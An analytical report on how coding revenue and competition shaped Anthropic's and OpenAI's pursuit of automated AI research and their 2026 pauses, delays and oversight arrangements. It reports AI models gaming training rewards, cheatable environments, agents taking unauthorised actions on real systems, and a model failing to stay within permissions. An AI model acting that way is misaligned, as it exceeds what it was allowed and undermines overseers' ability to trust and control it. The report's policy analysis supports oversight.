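| Automated research was already the aim | Labs keep the goal and look for other money | OpenAI's research use of agents kept growing |
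| Labs fear being overtaken | Labs continue for as long as their rivals do | Both Anthropic and OpenAI continued |
| Code is the easiest skill to train | Agents keep improving at work that a computer can score, whatever customers pay | Success on OpenAI's research tasks rose, but unevenly |
| Investors will fund the aim anyway | Companies without coding income keep raising money | Mirendil and Discovery Loop raised $2.2 billion in November and December |

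The evidence fits the rival explanations, but it doesn't rule out coding revenue as the motive. Anthropic's revenue is still growing, though more slowly. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat for about two months, but that is too short to test the motive because labs buy their computing long in advance.

A stall in coding revenue could also make a lab that depends on it automate its research faster, because the obvious way to win customers back is to build a better model. For a year or so, a company that cared only about sales would then do the same thing as one that cared only about self-improving AI. They would act differently when money ran short and they had to choose between research and products that brought in money sooner.

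Anthropic is some way from that point. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and that $70 billion of its commitments fall due over the next twelve months. Its longer-term plan is less secure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that investors cut their year-end forecasts, presumably for its run rate, to about $74 billion. Its 2028 target is $190 billion to $200 billion, more than two and a half times as much.

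The most telling evidence so far comes from investors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the November round valued Mirendil at $5 billion, five times its value in June. Investors evidently kept funding automated research despite slower growth at Anthropic.

### Which explanation fits each company

| Company | Main source of money when it took up the aim | Most likely role of coding revenue |
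|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors, then sales of model access | Accelerator, and possibly a cause of the present pace |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and investors | By-product at first, accelerator since mid-2026 |
| Google | Advertising | Little from its own sales, but Anthropic's success is a spur |
| Meta | Advertising | Neither cause nor accelerator |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sakana AI and the start-ups | Investors | Little or none directly |

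Meta's case is simple, because it wanted its agents for its own research and not to sell. xAI's case is much harder because its owner bought Cursor, a coding business, and there is too little public evidence to say whether the owner wanted the income, the technology or both.

Coding revenue matters most to Anthropic, which is also the hardest company to judge. Its March 2025 security threshold for automated researchers shows that it expected automated research, but not necessarily that it was pursuing it. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Harsh Mehta, who co-founded Mirendil, had started and led an effort at Anthropic to automate AI research and development. He spent barely a year there and had left by June 2026, so the effort probably began around the time Claude Code went on sale, though the dates don't show which came first.

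I think Anthropic would have tried to automate its research anyway. Amodei's account of his early thinking suggests this, as does the fact that competitors with very different sources of income adopted the same aim. Without coding customers, though, Anthropic would have had to ask investors for a large part of what it spends on research computing. Investors might have provided some of that money, but they have given start-ups with the same aim far less than Anthropic would have needed.

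## What did the companies do when caution could cost them income?

Several times in 2026, a lab had to choose between caution and work that could bring in money. If the need for coding income strongly constrains a lab, it would probably cut work that customers never see, such as experiments and tests, and keep selling its coding agents. A lab with more freedom would also hold back products that people would pay for. This is a rough test because in several cases the experiments themselves were dangerous, so stopping them was sensible regardless of the company's income.

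### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause costs a lab the most income when its lead is small. A lab a year ahead can stop for three months and still sell the best coding agent, but a lab one month ahead will probably lose customers.

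In the August version of the policy, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans for itself separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. It says it separates them because a single developer can only do so much. The two lists therefore show which measures Anthropic thinks the world needs but doesn't promise to take alone.

The rewrite was commercially convenient, because Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year. But one of the people who led it had been pushing for it for about a year, from around the time Claude Code launched, when the product earned almost nothing. Anthropic had also always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Competition explains the change better than coding revenue does, although the two are hard to separate when labs compete for coding customers.

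### Anthropic's freeze in April

Anthropic was more cautious in its next decisions. In February it had already discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze all changes to those environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and put each faulty environment back into use only after repairing it.

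The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that collects reactions to the company, Anthropic released a comparable model to the public on 9 June. The article also cites a Reuters report that Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models.

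Claude Code stayed on sale throughout and its revenue kept growing quickly, so Anthropic's caution cost it little in the short term. Customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, so a stronger model would partly have competed with its existing models for the same chips. The same decision would have cost much more for a lab with spare chips and too few customers.

### The summer pauses

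In July and August, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work after AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests.

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. This interrupted automated research, much of which requires coding agents to run code. The company restored limited access fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

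Some of that cost continues after a pause ends. OpenAI now monitors every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. This kind of safety spending grows with the amount of work that agents do.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August most of these had resumed, while some were still waiting for human review or a better monitoring system. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both leading labs had now stopped some work for safety reasons.

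Neither company stopped selling anything. Codex use grew quickly during these weeks, as did OpenAI's own use of agents for research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before the pause, so holding it back would have made little sense unless the company had found something wrong with it. The commentary considers the paused training environments the more expensive sacrifice.

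Pausing training affects sales only when the delayed model would have gone on sale, perhaps months later, and by then it is hard to tell what the pause cost. A company can delay a model that customers have never heard of much more easily than it can withdraw one they use every day.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

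On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI still gave its customers a new model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

Shelving a nearly finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing an experiment, because the company has already spent most of the money and is close to making sales. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate stalled in the autumn at about $50 billion, roughly $12 billion below its internal outlook. The shortfall probably came mainly from the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the next release, though shelving the earlier model may have contributed.

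OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it. Companies want an agent with access to their code to stay within its permissions, and most businesses that use agents already restrict them. An agent that broke into a customer's systems would have cost OpenAI far more than a late release. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up near-term sales to avoid a serious failure, but any careful software company might do the same.

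The broader pause doesn't seem to have held back OpenAI's research for long, since its researchers used far more agent time in October than in September. Either the most capable models became available again within weeks or the researchers used the others heavily.

### The model that Anthropic delayed

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft, The Indian Express reported. On 30 November, Amodei said publicly that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. That is a delay of at least six weeks, which he said Anthropic would use to improve the model's security and alignment. This was almost certainly the same delay the company had disclosed in the prospectus.

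According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab that is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead.

The delay looks smaller when measured in money. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If, for illustration, the new model raised this by a fifth and the delay only pushed the increase back six weeks, the company would lose about $1.6 billion, or just over 1% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. The loss would be much larger if a rival used those weeks to release a better coding model and win customers away, as seems to have happened in the summer.

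One sceptic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out, because large training runs often start late. But Anthropic gave investors the security reason in October, in a document for which it is legally liable, about a month before Amodei made it part of his case for slowing down. Inventing the reason would have meant taking a considerable legal risk for little benefit.

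Anthropic also said at the end of November that it would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. This restraint could cost the most, because Anthropic's customers move to new models so quickly, but it is too recent to judge. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so it had new models to sell while it waited.

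| Period (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | Coding products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | Changes to training environments, most new features, general release of Mythos Preview | About one month for the environments, about two before a comparable release | On sale |
| July and August | OpenAI | Some research use of its best models, training of upcoming models | Two weeks for most training, longer for the largest run | On sale |
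| July and August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | On sale |
| September onwards | OpenAI | Tool use by its most capable models, GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | On sale, with GPT-6.1 Sol added |
| November onwards | Anthropic | Start of the next model's training, new frontier releases | At least six weeks for training, open-ended for releases | Existing models on sale |

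Both labs gave up research time and at least one product they could have sold, so income doesn't fully determine what they do. But neither withdrew a coding product that customers were already using, and a full withdrawal would have been the hardest test of their caution. Each lab also had a recent model or a replacement on sale when it held a model back.

### What Anthropic commits to alone

Amodei published his general case for slowing down in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he blames partly "commercial incentives" for the risk that companies will race each other into carelessness. He proposes three steps:

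1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the other steps depend on rivals or governments. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Customers of a lab that waits alone can buy a better agent elsewhere, but if every lab waits three months, the labs keep their relative positions and customers have no reason to switch.

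Competitors who agree to release products more slowly may also break competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from limiting supply together. Amodei acknowledges that useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Anthropic said in August that it wanted a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism. Its reluctance to promise more therefore has legal as well as commercial reasons, but no law stops a company from slowing down by itself.

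Anthropic took the same position with investors. On thezvi, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept the evaluators but wouldn't limit the pace of frontier development by itself. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic called more capable models essential for attracting customers and growing, and warned that stronger safeguards could delay those models and weaken its competitive position.

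The prospectus also gives an example of caution that would directly reduce sales. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 5% to 7% of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, from customers who broke its rules. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, then restricts or blocks their access. It expects their share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves, but says the effect on its revenue is uncertain. Faster enforcement could cost it more than the illustrative six-week delay.

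In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and the February rewrite removed a published condition for stopping.

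Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good also gives the company a safety reason to care about income. He thinks Anthropic can pull other labs towards better practices, and that its pull is stronger when it leads. A lab that believes this will see lost customers as lost influence, so commercial pressure can affect even people who care little about money. Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works from behind, though less well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi builds on that concession, arguing that a lab in second place could set an example without speeding up the race as much, which weakens the argument for staying in front.

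### The fourteen-day wait

In the second essay, Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every lab, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it.

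Anthropic has chosen a rule that slows its research by restricting automation but has little or no effect on its coding income. A model usually needs some weeks of testing between the end of training and its release, so the 14 days may be over before a customer could have bought it.

The wait also delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they do in 14 days what would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they lose a little over two days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven. The delay grows as AI contributes more to the research, which is useful in a safety rule.

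The wait matters most if research becomes extremely fast. If each model could build its successor in a few days, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. At today's pace, though, a 14-day wait hardly slows Anthropic, because its frontier models come out weeks or months apart.

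In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress halted during each wait, six waits would delay that point by only 84 days. On the calculation above, the delay would be about two weeks if each model made researchers 20% faster, and six weeks if each doubled their speed. Häggström thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

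His objection to the gap between the two waits is a serious one even for someone who doesn't share his estimate of the danger. The 14 days Anthropic waits voluntarily is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei says the law should require. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition limits the company. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment, so the next few models will show whether the wait gets longer without a law.

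### Approval, evaluators and audits

Restraint is less reliable because it depends on each company's willingness to lose money. A few arrangements are meant to change that, either by requiring human approval for certain decisions or by making promises easier to check.

Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control of AI-led research. At the end of the month, Amodei listed several measures already in force. Before a more powerful training run, staff write a risk assessment and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve it. He described the measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", so they were not yet settled policy. The officer also doesn't decide which of thousands of experiments Claude should run between training runs. Requiring approval for each experiment would remove much of the saving that makes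 automated research attractive, and a lab in a close race would find that hard to accept.

Six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. The precedent is banking, where some regulators permanently place supervisors inside banks. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says evaluators can check the "nuts and bolts" of what a company does.

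The evaluators make it easier to catch a lab that breaks its promises, though they don't change what a lab earns by moving quickly. Easier detection could matter a lot for conditional promises. If Anthropic will slow down only when OpenAI does, it needs a way to know that OpenAI has. If both labs had trustworthy evaluators, each could see the other slow down.

The arrangement has weaknesses so far. Mowshowitz argues that the labs haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker reports that the published version of METR's November report lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The same article gives METR's estimate that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent twofold speed-up came from AI. That would make AI's own contribution about 1.7 to 1.8 times, depending on how one divides the speed-up, which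 is close to the twofold threshold that Anthropic has warned it may soon meet. It is useful for evaluators to find this out, but they can't make the company act on it.

Audit laws in Illinois and California give outside checks some legal force. An audit gives a company more reason to follow its safety plan, but if the company writes the plan itself, an auditor can mostly check only whether it kept its own promises. Mowshowitz worries about this. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He concludes that a lab can submit one document for the law and work from another.

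State rules also concentrate on models that companies release commercially. A lab that used a powerful model only internally could speed up its research a great deal before such a rule applied. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments to cover training and internal use as well, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also wants new models to be tested independently and the government to be able to block unsafe ones. That power would affect the incentive more than an audit would, because a lab couldn't earn anything from a blocked model.

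The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but binds them less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A signatory that is losing coding customers can ignore it with no penalty except damage to its reputation.

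Amodei's best reason for asking for a federal law is that it would bind Anthropic's rivals at the same time. It would also suit Anthropic commercially. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, told his followers that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out. Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Punto Informatico notes that a Democratic majority in the new Congress may make a law more likely, although President Trump could veto it. Until a law passes, Anthropic can advocate a rule that would cost it money while avoiding most of that cost.

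### Founders, trust and shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold shares at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, more than any earlier share sale. Most of the money went to Anthropic, which raised another $26 billion privately from business partners.

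Anthropic's outside shareholders can't force it to choose income over caution. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, however many ordinary shares the company issues. If an investment fund bought a tenth of the ordinary shares and demanded the release of a model Anthropic was holding back, the fund would have about 5% of the votes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Google and Amazon own large stakes, but their shares have no votes, according to Mowshowitz.

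Under this structure, shareholders can't stop the founders from slowing down or from racing. The trust could check the founders through the board, but Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left, and sees it as a good governance body with no special expertise in AI safety.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. According to Observer, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status gives directors legal protection if they reject a profitable release, but it doesn't oblige them to reject one, because they could argue just as well that humanity benefits from having Claude sooner. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders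 with a substantial holding can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests.

The share sale makes restraint more affordable for Anthropic. The company's own proceeds of about $79 billion, plus $26 billion from partners, would bring its cash and short-term investments to about $237 billion, before counting what it has spent since September. That is more than three times the commitments that fall due within a year, so even a six-month delay wouldn't bankrupt it. On the first day of trading, Amodei said the money strengthened the company's resolve. He promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

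Investors who paid $111.50 a share also expected fast growth, and Anthropic needs that growth to meet its commitments after the next few years. Lucas Wyland Walter, a co-founder of two software companies, told Observer that Anthropic must persuade investors that caution gives it a commercial edge and is "not a reason for slower growth". That case is easy to make when customers pay for reliable agents, but harder for safety measures that benefit people who will never be customers, such as waiting before a model helps to build its successor.

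Some of the new investors have a further interest in speed because they earn more when Anthropic trains larger models and serves more customers. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, which took part in the private sale, design or make chips, while Alphabet and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power. These companies cannot set Anthropic's pace, but it depends on several of them for future supplies.

Shareholders can still encourage caution. A catastrophe would destroy the value of their shares, so they have reason to fear one, especially if they plan to hold for decades. Public companies also have to disclose more, which is how outsiders first learned of the delayed model. The first market reaction to restraint was favourable, with Anthropic's shares rising by about 8% on the day Amodei published his second essay, according to The Straits Times. One day's rise is weak evidence, though, and investors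 may have liked the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the market could still put pressure on the company through its employees. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, and engineers who see the price fall after a long delay may leave for a lab that is moving faster. Anthropic employees who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. Most other restrictions on existing holders last for up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027. A delay announced after that would affect the value of shares that many of Anthropic's researchers could sell immediately.
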